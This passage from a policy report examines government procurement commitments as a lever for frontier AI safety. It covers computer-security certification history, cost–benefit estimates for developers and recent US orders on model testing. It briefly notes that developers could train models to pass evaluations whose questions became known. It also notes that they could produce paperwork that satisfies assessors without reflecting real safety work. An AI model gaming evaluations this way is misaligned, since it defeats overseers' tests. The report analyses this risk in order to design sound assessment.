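Advocates and buyers also disagreed about how to apply the standard. Yukins thinks agencies should have scored accessibility along with a product's other technical qualities, which would have rewarded better products without excluding important competitors. Many advocates wanted a minimum standard for eligibility, because an agency that scores accessibility can give it up for speed or a lower price. Yukins argues that the dispute distracted agencies from working out a scoring system that might have met both concerns. Contracting officers could not settle the dispute themselves because,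 although they know how much extra to pay for faster delivery, they are not trained to judge how much accessibility is worth.

More than two decades later, the government does not meet its own standard. GSA's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* gives the technology that agencies use an average score of 1.96 on a five-point scale. About half the agencies do not routinely test it. Only 37 percent of the most-viewed public web pages conform, according to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*. Agencies build many of these pages themselves, so the figures do not directly measure vendors' performance. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) also notes that buying practices have become stronger. Still, vendors risk little by selling noncompliant products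 to agencies that rarely test them. An AI commitment that relied on developers' own documents would have the same weakness.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

Computer security is the closest precedent for the AI proposal. Governments tried to change how companies designed a complicated product by having experts test it and buying only the versions that passed.

The effort began with the American military, which wanted computers that could hold secret files while serving people without a security clearance. In 1972, an expert panel estimated that the lack of such machines was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. The Pentagon first paid researchers to build them. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to publish criteria and let companies design products that met them. In this report's terms, that was a move from push to pull funding, though without guaranteed orders. The National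 Security Agency (NSA) opened an evaluation centre in 1981 and published the criteria in 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book.

Lipner, who worked on the early research and reviewed the criteria before publication, recounts their history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The Orange Book sorted products into classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1. A C2 system let users decide who could open their files and kept a record of who did. From B1 upwards, the computer itself enforced secrecy, so a user with a secret file could not pass it to someone without clearance. The NSA's staff expected vendors to qualify quickly at C2 and then move up to B2 and beyond as the market grew.

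Vendors found the criteria much less clear than they had expected. A 1982 draft had listed example products for each class, with IBM's security product RACF as a candidate for C2. In 1984, RACF received only a C1. People at the time attributed this to the lack of a safeguard that stops a new file from containing data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the computer down too much, although a competing product had it and received a C2.

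The final version of the Orange Book left out the examples, so evaluators had only the text. The people who wrote it shared years of experience and knew what they meant by phrases like "named objects", but other people did the evaluations. Vendors and evaluators argued over such points in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents even for C2, where the book required little. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own engineers did not use. AI developers could easily do the same, since much of what an assessor sees of a company's safety work is paperwork.

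By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or higher. Few customers wanted such systems, even within the government. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product that year because the market was too small, and IBM gave away its B2 system to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it. The government had told companies what to build but had not promised to buy it, as it would under an AMC.

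The NSA's centre then set a lower target. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national-security information to use C2 systems. Lipner's figures suggest that the policy worked, though late. Vendors completed 14 evaluations across all levels from 1988 to 1991 and 39 from 1992 to 1995, with the peak in 1994, two years after the deadline. Some of these were for new versions of products that had already passed. Most vendors had their standard operating system evaluated, and agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been evaluated.

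The features that C2 required are common today, but Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. The stricter controls never caught on. Private companies had no use for a system that sorted users by security clearance, and in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, such controls made a military message system almost unusable. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and that the drawbacks of the whole effort probably outweighed the benefits.

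His judgement deserves weight, but he also worked on the vendors' side and later ran Microsoft's programme for writing secure software, an approach to product safety that competes with outside evaluation. The evaluation counts support him on the high classes but less so on C2, where the government asked for something vendors could add to a product they already sold.

For AI, the size of the government's share therefore matters most for criteria that are expensive to meet and that private customers don't want. AI has one advantage over computers, because a computer maker could leave the strict controls out of the version it sold to banks, while a developer that protects a model from theft protects it for all its customers.

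### The Common Criteria and recognition among allies

The NSA's centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. A company selling on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. Governments began talks on a single system in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade they had agreed on the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results, according to Lipner. Allied governments have therefore already agreed on criteria and trusted each other's tests, which is part of what the AI proposal would require.

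An evaluation usually starts from a protection profile, a document that lists the threats a type of product, such as a firewall, must withstand and the security functions it needs. The vendor describes how its product meets the profile and pays a laboratory that the national authority has approved. The laboratory examines the documents, tests the product and reports to the authority, which issues the certificate. Because the vendor pays the laboratory, there is a risk of the lenient inspection that Bova and colleagues identified. For a product at the middle levels of scrutiny, an evaluation could cost several hundred thousand dollars and take a year or more.

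Certificates were often out of date by the time they arrived. A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, but the vendor keeps fixing and replacing the product. The same problem affected evaluations under the Orange Book, which preceded the Common Criteria. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) records that Windows NT 4.0, on sale since 1996, completed its Orange Book evaluation on 2 December 1999. Its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale less than three months after the evaluation ended. A buyer who insisted on the certificate had to use the older system, and one who installed a security update no longer had exactly the product the evaluators had tested. An evaluation this slow would certify frontier AI models that few customers still used.

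It is also doubtful that certified products were safer. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack" than others. Evaluation may still have had some effect, because the vendors who could afford it sold widely used products, which attackers and researchers concentrate on. But a large effect should have been visible. The laboratories mainly checked that a product had the right security features and that its documents were in order, while attackers looked for mistakes in the rest of the code.

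From about 2005, some member governments also questioned whether the evaluations worked. The members eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit, and they turned to narrower profiles that specify particular features and the tests for each. In early 2014, the American authority announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, once the main purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

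The governments revised their recognition arrangement the same year. Until then, each had accepted the others' certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of scrutiny. Under the revised arrangement, they accept a certificate automatically only if the laboratory tested the product against a profile the members developed together or at one of the two lowest levels. Joint profiles make results easier to compare because laboratories in different countries run the same tests.

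This made evaluations more consistent but less ambitious. A narrow test is quick and repeatable, but it leaves out whatever nobody thought of when the profile was written, and for AI the unexpected failures may be the most serious. The allies' experience suggests that they could agree fairly easily on whether a developer had run a particular test properly, but less easily on whether a model was safe. A certificate that implied a model was safe would mislead buyers.

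### When guidance becomes a condition of sale

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began as White House guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services, such as online storage. It gave agencies a common security baseline, so that each did not have to repeat the whole analysis. As Tillipman recounts, approval soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote the programme into law. Getting approved has often taken providers a year or more of work and cost them several hundred thousand dollars or more.

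The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took longer to become binding. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on how to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon published the first version in 2020, and industry lobbying then narrowed and delayed the requirements. CMMC came into general use in new contracts only in November 2025. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle of the three levels would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years, excluding the security improvements needed to pass.

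Tillipman sees a common pattern in which a scoring advantage changes what suppliers do and officials later turn it into an eligibility requirement. But both of her examples, FedRAMP and CMMC, are programmes that did become requirements, and the higher classes of the Orange Book show that an official standard can also fall out of use. FedRAMP and CMMC probably survived because they applied to things agencies were already buying in large amounts, so a company could see how much business it would lose by staying out.

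Both programmes also show how a buying rule can affect companies that never sell to the government. A defence contractor that has to certify its own compliance faces legal penalties if a supplier's failure makes the certificate false, so it writes the same requirements into its suppliers' contracts. The criteria could reach an AI developer in this way if its model runs inside a contractor's software. They would not reach a model sold only to private customers for work the government does not fund.

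In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes and then considered a version of FedRAMP for AI developers. They expect it to achieve a medium level of security, lower than legislation could. Only developers that want federal business would take part, and overly strict requirements would drive some of them away. They also think the option to leave has an advantage, because it limits the burden on the industry if the rules prove too costly.

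Small companies are the most likely to leave. An assessment that costs $105,000 is trivial for a frontier AI developer but may be more than a small contractor earns from the government in a year. If an AI commitment passed its requirements down to every firm that builds on a qualifying model, many small suppliers could leave without the model becoming any safer.

### The joint pledge on steel and cement

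The Industrial Deep Decarbonisation Initiative, which the UN's industrial development agency coordinates, tried to combine the buying power of several governments. Public construction uses a great deal of steel and cement, whose production emits a lot of carbon. Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the governments that backed the initiative's procurement pledge at the COP28 climate conference in December 2023.

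Governments could choose among several levels of ambition. At the lowest level, they would by 2025 require disclosure of the emissions from steel and cement used in public projects. At higher levels, they would require low-emission materials from 2030 and, in some flagship projects, materials made with almost no emissions.

The pledge did not commit the governments to buy a stated quantity, pay a stated price or set aside any money. Each government could also choose how strict to be, so a product that counted as low-emission in one country might not count in another. A steelmaker deciding whether to build a cleaner plant therefore could not work out how much it would sell.

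The pledge also did not protect suppliers from a change of government. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American policy of buying low-carbon materials. The United States had been the largest economy in the group, and it owed steelmakers no compensation for the change.

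## What allied governments' purchases are worth to AI developers

Allied governments can influence an AI developer with their purchases only if losing those purchases would hurt the developer. So far, governments account for only a small share of the biggest developers' revenue, although their spending is growing quickly.

### What governments spend on AI

In 2025, British public bodies awarded 521 AI contracts worth £1.17 billion, twice the previous year's total, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026). The data company Tussell counted only £3.45 billion from January 2018 to July 2025, according to Horton's *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (2025).

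Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public buying, says that American federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, or about $2.8 billion a year. The total would reach $91.8 billion only if agencies placed every order the contracts allow.

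The Pentagon accounts for 98.9 percent of that potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for the civilian agencies. An American purchase commitment that excluded the military would therefore be small.

There seem to be no comparable counts for the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea or Australia. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, but most of this pays for things that AI developers don't sell, such as roads and medicines. The EU has about six and a half times Britain's population, so if its public bodies awarded AI contracts at the British rate per person, those contracts would be worth about €9 billion a year, less than half a percent of the €2 trillion.

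Some governments also fund their own AI capacity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes an EU tender for up to seven large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public funding, and a South Korean programme that supports domestic model developers. Little of this money is likely to be spent on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### How much of the money reaches developers

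Much of what governments record as AI spending pays for consultants and contractors. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* says 98 percent of US federal AI spending falls within "a narrow band of technical and advisory services". In Britain, public bodies awarded £88 million of AI contracts in June and July 2025, including a single £35 million contract between National Highways and the consulting firm Deloitte. A contractor may pay a developer for access to a model, but the contract totals don't show how much.

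The totals also miss some purchases, because public bodies can use AI without signing an AI contract. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* found that they often get it through cloud services and office software they already pay for, or through free pilots.

Anthropic's court filings give a more direct measure. The company sued in March 2026 after the Pentagon blacklisted it. Its head of public-sector sales said it had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector that year, and he had projected growth to several billion dollars within five years. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises the filings.

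Anthropic tied about $150 million of its $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue to existing and expected Pentagon contracts. That leaves roughly $350 million, or 70 percent, for civilian agencies and sales through contractors and resellers. The indirect sales were probably a large part of that remainder, because an Anthropic executive warned that most or all of the $500 million could disappear if defence contractors cut ties with the company. A joint commitment that counted only direct purchases would miss much of the market.

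### How this compares with developers' revenues

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). That is about $184 million a day. Even if Anthropic had won every AI contract that Britain awarded in 2025, the total would equal eight or nine days of revenue at that rate.

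The $81 billion run rate in the title is less reliable. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 months of subscriptions, so one strong month can raise it a lot. Four times the third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. The $500 million that Anthropic expected from the public sector is less than 1 percent of that, though Anthropic made the forecast when it was a much smaller company.

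OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Google Cloud's was $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's figure overstates its sales of AI models because it includes ordinary cloud services and, according to Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (2026), systems built around Google's own chips.

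Developers don't need governments for capital either. Investors paid about $93.5 billion for shares in Anthropic's initial public offering, based on the share count and price Anthropic (2026) announced in November. OpenAI may be keener on government business. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

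### The participation test with real figures

A developer that cares only about profit will qualify if its expected profit from governments' incremental purchases exceeds C, the full cost of qualifying. The estimates below keep the earlier assumptions of a four-year programme, an 80 percent chance of qualifying, a 10 percent chance each year that the programme ends for good, and a 10 percent discount rate.

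Estimates for Anthropic provide a more realistic margin. PitchBook (2026) estimates that the company kept about 44 percent of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives roughly 50 percent. The margin on government sales may be lower, since OpenAI and Anthropic have given American federal agencies special prices, according to GovWin's *A Roundup of Recent Federal AI Activities*. At 44 percent, each dollar of yearly incremental purchases is worth about 87 cents to the developer over the four years.

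Any estimate of how much one developer could sell to these governments is partly guesswork. Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have about 11 times Britain's population, so if they all spent as much per person as Britain, they would award about $17 billion of AI contracts a year. The middle case assumes that a tenth of this is split equally among three frontier AI developers, which gives each roughly $600 million a year. The low case halves both the total spending and the share that goes to developers. The high case doubles the spending and raises the share to 15 percent.

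For the United States, the low case adds the $500 million that Anthropic expected in 2026, the middle case $1 billion and the high case $3 billion. The high figure may be plausible, since insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

The last assumption is the share of these sales that depends on qualifying. The low case uses 10 percent, for a scoring advantage that seldom changes who wins a contract. The middle case uses 25 percent. The high case uses 100 percent, which requires a minimum requirement for eligibility that the developer believes governments will enforce.

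| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales that is incremental | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Yearly sales per developer, without the US | $150 million | $600 million | $1.7 billion |
| Value of the promise, without the US | $13 million | $131 million | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly sales per developer, with the US | $650 million | $1.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Value of the promise, with the US | $57 million | $350 million | $4.1 billion |

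Nobody has published an estimate of C for a frontier AI developer, but the cost of delaying a release gives a sense of scale. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, each week of delay would cost about $57 million in profit. In the middle case, the promise would cover the cost of about two weeks of delay in total over the four years without the United States, and about six with it. A developer that releases several models a year would soon use that up.

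In the middle case, the promise could therefore pay for tests that developers run alongside their other work, outside assessors and some extra security, but not for holding back each new model for a month. In the high case with the United States, it would cover more than a year of delay in total.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the middle case with the United States, where the promise is worth $350 million.

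| Input | Less favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales that is incremental | 10%: $140 million | 100%: $1.4 billion |
| Yearly sales per developer | $650 million: $142 million | $4.7 billion: $1.0 billion |
| Margin | 14.5%: $115 million | 50%: $397 million |
| Yearly chance that the programme ends | 30%: $206 million | 0%: $446 million |

The incremental share makes the biggest difference, and governments have more control over it than over the other inputs because they can set a floor instead of offering a small scoring advantage, as long as developers believe they would enforce the floor. The 14.5 percent margin is Anthropic's adjusted operating income as a share of its third-quarter revenue. It is probably too low for an extra sale because it is calculated after subtracting some costs that don't rise with each new customer.

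### Whether governments could go without a developer

In February 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon made this claim during a dispute, and insiders had told Axios in March that rivals might need months to match Anthropic's models for warfare. Still, it suggests that even a demanding customer can replace a leading developer within months if it has other good models to choose from.

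Despite the threat and the blacklisting that followed, Anthropic kept refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing government business did not cripple the company. A developer might give way more easily on testing or security, where it has no principle to defend.

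Governments would find it harder to refuse several developers at once than to refuse one, because only a few companies make the best models. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries with weaker AI than their rivals risk losing business, being overwhelmed by AI-generated paperwork and legal challenges, and leaving themselves open to attack. This argument is strongest for cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model, and weaker for office work. Open Contracting Partnership found that public bodies mostly buy off-the-shelf tools for lower-risk tasks such as writing and managing documents. Last year's model may be good enough for these tasks, so a safety floor would be more believable if it started with them.

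Developers also have a limited supply of computing power. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). If a developer is short of chips and a bank would pay the same price for the same capacity, a government order adds nothing to the developer's profit, so the margin in the participation test falls to zero however large the order. Governments would have to pay more than the bank, or commit early enough for the developer to add capacity for them.

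Leicht argues that a seller could hurt countries that import AI by repeatedly raising its prices, cutting back supply when computing power is scarce, or stopping supply altogether. Countries can't store the output of an AI service against a shortage, as they can with oil. Leicht recommends using several suppliers, making it easy to switch between models, and negotiating jointly with other countries. Governments that did this would also be better able to enforce a floor.

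Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another fallback, and a seller can't switch them off once a government has a copy. Leicht puts them about a generation behind the best models, while Brookings says near-frontier Chinese ones cost very little to obtain. They improve a government's bargaining position on price, but they are an awkward substitute in a safety programme because they would have to meet its criteria too. A ministry that rejected an American model for inadequate testing and then installed an untested Chinese one would defeat the programme's purpose.

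### What Washington can do to a deal among allies

Even if a developer is willing to sell, its government may not let it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the same thing could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

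An AMC pays only on delivery, so allied governments would keep their money during such a suspension, but they would lose tools their staff relied on. The developer's expected loss is smaller. If the risk of another directive raised the yearly chance of the programme ending from 10 to 15 percent, the promise's value in the middle case without the United States would fall from $131 million to about $115 million.

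The US government might also object to a coalition that left it out. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs that AI depends on. Japan and South Korea were early members, and the EU joined in June 2026. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings writes that the immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but that the draft doesn't mention China and is broad enough to cover other groups.

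The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it. A commitment to buy mostly American models might not count as a conflict. The risk would grow if the allies' criteria were stricter than Washington's and excluded an American company. Brookings expects that the United States could respond to independent projects by attaching conditions to advanced chip sales or tightening the terms of cloud contracts.

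Leaving the United States out would therefore make the coalition poorer and more exposed to American pressure. Including it would bring in much more money, but the commitment would depend heavily on a government that has ordered its agencies to stop using one leading developer's models. Brookings recommends that middle powers such as Europe, Japan and South Korea make binding purchases from one another, mainly of industrial AI. This could give smaller suppliers a dependable market, but it would do little to change how American frontier developers behave.

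### Why reputation may matter more than the contracts

Supporters of a joint commitment can reply that private customers watch what governments buy. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group. If qualifying for the commitment raised its business revenue by 1 percent, Anthropic would gain about $540 million a year, more than the $400 million in additional government purchases in the middle case that includes the United States.

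Anthropic's court filings show that a government's judgement of a developer can also affect its business with private customers. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million were disrupted, and one financial-technology customer halved a $10 million contract. The chief financial officer said the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the roughly $150 million a year tied directly to the Pentagon.

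These figures probably overstate the effect of a safety certificate. Anthropic was asking a court for help, so it had a strong reason to emphasise the damage. The Pentagon had also labelled it a risk to national security, which gave defence contractors a practical reason to leave. A bank would not have that reason to avoid a developer that merely lacked a certificate. Evidence from California's green buildings suggests that private buyers sometimes follow a government's lead, but nobody has measured this for AI.

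The benefit to reputation also depends on how many developers qualify. The first to qualify can advertise the certificate as an advantage over its rivals. Once they all have it, it no longer sets any of them apart, though a developer that later lost it could still lose customers.

The risk to their reputation could also discourage developers from applying. A developer that applies and fails could lose private customers worth far more than the government contracts, while one that never applies can say it wasn't interested. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping first attempts confidential and publishing only the names of qualifying developers.

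Contracts and reputation may not be enough to get developers to meet the most expensive criteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. If so, Anthropic might agree to more scrutiny for a modest reward, but it would delay its models only if its competitors had to do the same.

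## What governments have done so far when they buy AI

Britain has made an AMC for AI chips, but not for AI models. American agencies have begun to attach conditions to the models they buy, but so far few of those conditions have much to do with safety.

### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

Britain's AI minister promised in a letter to a House of Lords committee that the government would act as a "first customer" for new kinds of AI chip (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). It would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. The promise was subject to due diligence, which left the government some room to back out.

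In June 2026, the government raised the sum to £150 million and limited it to inference chips, which run trained AI models. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* defines an AMC much as the economists do, as a binding commitment that relies on "pre-agreed technical specifications". But it says only that these chips must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware", which could mean faster answers, cheaper answers or lower energy use. The state of the art also moves, so a chip that beats every rival in 2026 may no longer stand out by the time it is in use. Bidders presumably received a more exact specification, but a company that had only the public announcements couldn't have worked out whether its design would qualify.

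The chips will go into a new £750 million national supercomputer. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still expected to award the AMC contracts that summer, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might host the machine. The first phase, which includes the AMC chips, should start running in early 2028. DSIT plans to buy another £250 million of specialised chips for a second phase in the 2029–30 financial year. The remaining £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure.

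The government announced the winners on 6 December 2026. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, share contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The award came months late, and a different department and secretary of state announced it, but it included almost all the promised money. This is mildly encouraging evidence that governments keep such promises.

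The timetable is less encouraging, because one government buying one kind of product, mainly for its performance, took just over a year to get from a promise to contracts. Several governments that had to agree on criteria for testing, security and transparency would probably take longer, and frontier AI developers would release several models in the meantime.

It is also unclear how much difference the promise made. Fractile raised more than £500 million in November 2026, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). If the three winners split the AMC equally, each would get about £49 million, less than a tenth of what Fractile raised in that round. Fractile could clearly pay for its research without the contract. The promise came a year before the round and may have helped to attract investors, but nobody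 can separate its effect from that of the general enthusiasm for AI chips.

A contract may be worth more to these companies as proof that the product works. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) argues that many chip companies will struggle to get past the prototype stage without a credible early customer, particularly in markets dominated by established global suppliers. A government that buys chips for a public supercomputer becomes that customer, and the researchers who use the machine will try the chips on many tasks. Frontier AI developers don't need this kind of help, because they already have millions of users.

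The British state has invested in two of the winners and is also their customer. Its Sovereign AI fund took part in a funding round that OLIX announced in August and invested in Fractile in November, shortly before the contracts. Combining push and pull funding makes sense for young companies, as the Serum Institute's slow progress in the vaccine programme suggests. But a government that owns part of an AI developer has a financial reason to want that developer to qualify. In a joint commitment, the other governments would be right to insist that a third-party assessor decide whether it does.

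The AMC's purpose is industrial. The plan aims to build competitive chip companies in Britain, get their products into use and make the country a leading place to develop AI hardware. The announcement of the award begins with the 450 jobs that the contracts are supposed to create. The plan says that government can set expectations for security in the systems it buys, but the public criterion for the AMC covers only performance. A separate £18 million research programme funds hardware security. It is push funding and about an eighth the size of the AMC.

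Safety may still benefit indirectly. Fractile's founder expects the AI Security Institute to be among the users of the new chips, which would give it more computing power for its tests. The £250 million purchase still to come would also be a fairly easy place to try out a security criterion, because a chip's features are easier to specify and test than a model's properties.

### How an American order becomes a contract clause

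In 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directed agencies to buy only language models that met two "Unbiased AI Principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An executive order instructs officials and does not by itself bind companies, but Tillipman describes how this one came to bind them.

The White House budget office, which oversees federal purchasing policy, first issued a memo on how agencies should apply the principles. The Department of Energy then sent its contracting officers an acquisition letter requiring them to put an AI clause in the relevant tenders and contracts. A supplier that breaks the clause may lose the contract. The clause also binds subcontractors at every tier, so it could apply to a developer that has signed nothing with the department.

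The letter treats compliance as "material" to eligibility for award and payment. Under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, a contractor that certifies compliance with a material requirement may be sued if the certification turns out to be wrong.

All this took about a year and needed no new statute. Governments could presumably add a requirement for pre-deployment evaluation to contracts just as quickly. But they can also add poorly defined criteria in the same way. People disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a political question, and two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A supplier that can lose its contract over such a standard depends on the judgement of whichever official is in charge. It also can't calculate its chance of qualifying, which it would need to do before investing in response to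 an AMC.

Draft terms for civilian agencies would require companies to make their models available for "any lawful use", according to Best Practice AI's *How are governments using public procurement policy to shape AI development*. A developer whose ordinary terms of service forbid certain lawful uses would have to drop those limits for federal customers.

The American terms are compatible with some safety criteria. A developer can test a model thoroughly, publish the results, guard the model against theft and still let an agency use it for anything legal. But if the criteria also give credit for limits on dangerous uses, the American terms would penalise developers for what the other governments were paying them to do.

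A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gives defence and intelligence agencies a broader instruction. They must end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes companies that are only subcontractors. Agencies therefore have to consider how a company behaves as well as what it delivers. British law would make that difficult, as its rules on conditions of participation show.

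### Voluntary access before release

Executive Order 14409, signed in early June 2026, comes closer to the AMC's criteria. It concerns models with advanced hacking abilities and directs officials to develop a classified set of tests for them. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

Developers may ask for that decision while a model is still in development. They may also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners". Developers help choose these partners, whose early access is meant to improve the defences of critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly bars using this section to create a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

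An earlier draft had a 90-day window. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Twelve days later, the president signed the version with the 30-day window.

At the previous section's estimate of $57 million in lost profit a week, a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic around $730 million and a 30-day delay around $240 million. The real cost of giving access is probably much lower, since a developer can let officials test a model while it finishes its own checks. Still, the potential loss helps explain the phone calls about the length of the window.

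Tillipman compares being "covered" to a risk label, because it means that a model is capable enough to need special handling. It is not a mark of quality, so a developer can take part in the whole process with a badly protected model and truthfully say so. An AMC would have to pay for passing a standard that a model can fail.

### How a voluntary scheme can become compulsory

OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic called the order an important step. Tillipman offers several reasons why companies would welcome a voluntary scheme. They expected to help write the details, cooperating helps them argue against a compulsory scheme, and they all want to sell more to the federal government.

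She argues that the government can use its purchasing in three ways to make the scheme compulsory in practice, whatever the order says about licences.

Congress could require agencies by statute to buy only from participating developers. The proposed model is Section 508, the accessibility law. This is the most visible option and the hardest to reverse, but it needs a majority.

The US president could set conditions on AI purchases through the executive branch's own rules, as with the order on "woke AI". The Office of Management and Budget issues a memo, and agencies change their purchasing regulations or make exceptions to them. Interim guidance can take effect before the regulations are changed.

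Without a general rule, individual agencies could still favor developers that take part in the testing, one contract at a time. An agency can give a bidder a better technical score for having taken part. Before awarding a contract, an American contracting officer must also decide whether the company is "responsible", meaning able and fit to do the work. The officer can count participation where it bears on security or performance. A main contractor can also require participation from the developer whose model it uses. Each decision is small, and participation may look voluntary, but a developer that stayed out would be at a disadvantage on contract after contract.

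Tillipman expects agencies to use the testing scheme because they can't replace it. A purchasing office lacks the staff and classified information to judge a model's hacking abilities, and no official wants to have chosen the model behind a major incident. Some links between testing and government purchasing already exist. In March 2026, CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. The June order also asks the federal cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

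This account of what agencies can do is convincing, but it gives less reason to expect that they will do it. Tillipman writes that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, and her examples, FedRAMP and CMMC, did. But the American policy of buying low-carbon steel and cement, which also rested on an executive order, did not. Schemes seem to last when they are written into statute or formal regulations before the government changes.

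Tillipman objects that nobody outside the scheme can see the standard. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court. A company that loses a contract can challenge the published terms of the tender, but it may never learn how its model did on the tests behind them. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She wants a public standard with confidential tests, run by accredited assessors, and would leave only the classified details to the NSA. An AMC would also need to keep its standard public and its tests confidential.

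### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how far a government can go when a supplier refuses its terms. The government refused to accept any restrictions, including Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It banned the company's models from federal agencies and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems.

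The government argues that Anthropic is a security risk because it can influence how its models behave even when the military is using them. This argument has some merit, since a commander would not want a supplier to be able to change or restrict a system during an operation because it disapproved of the mission.

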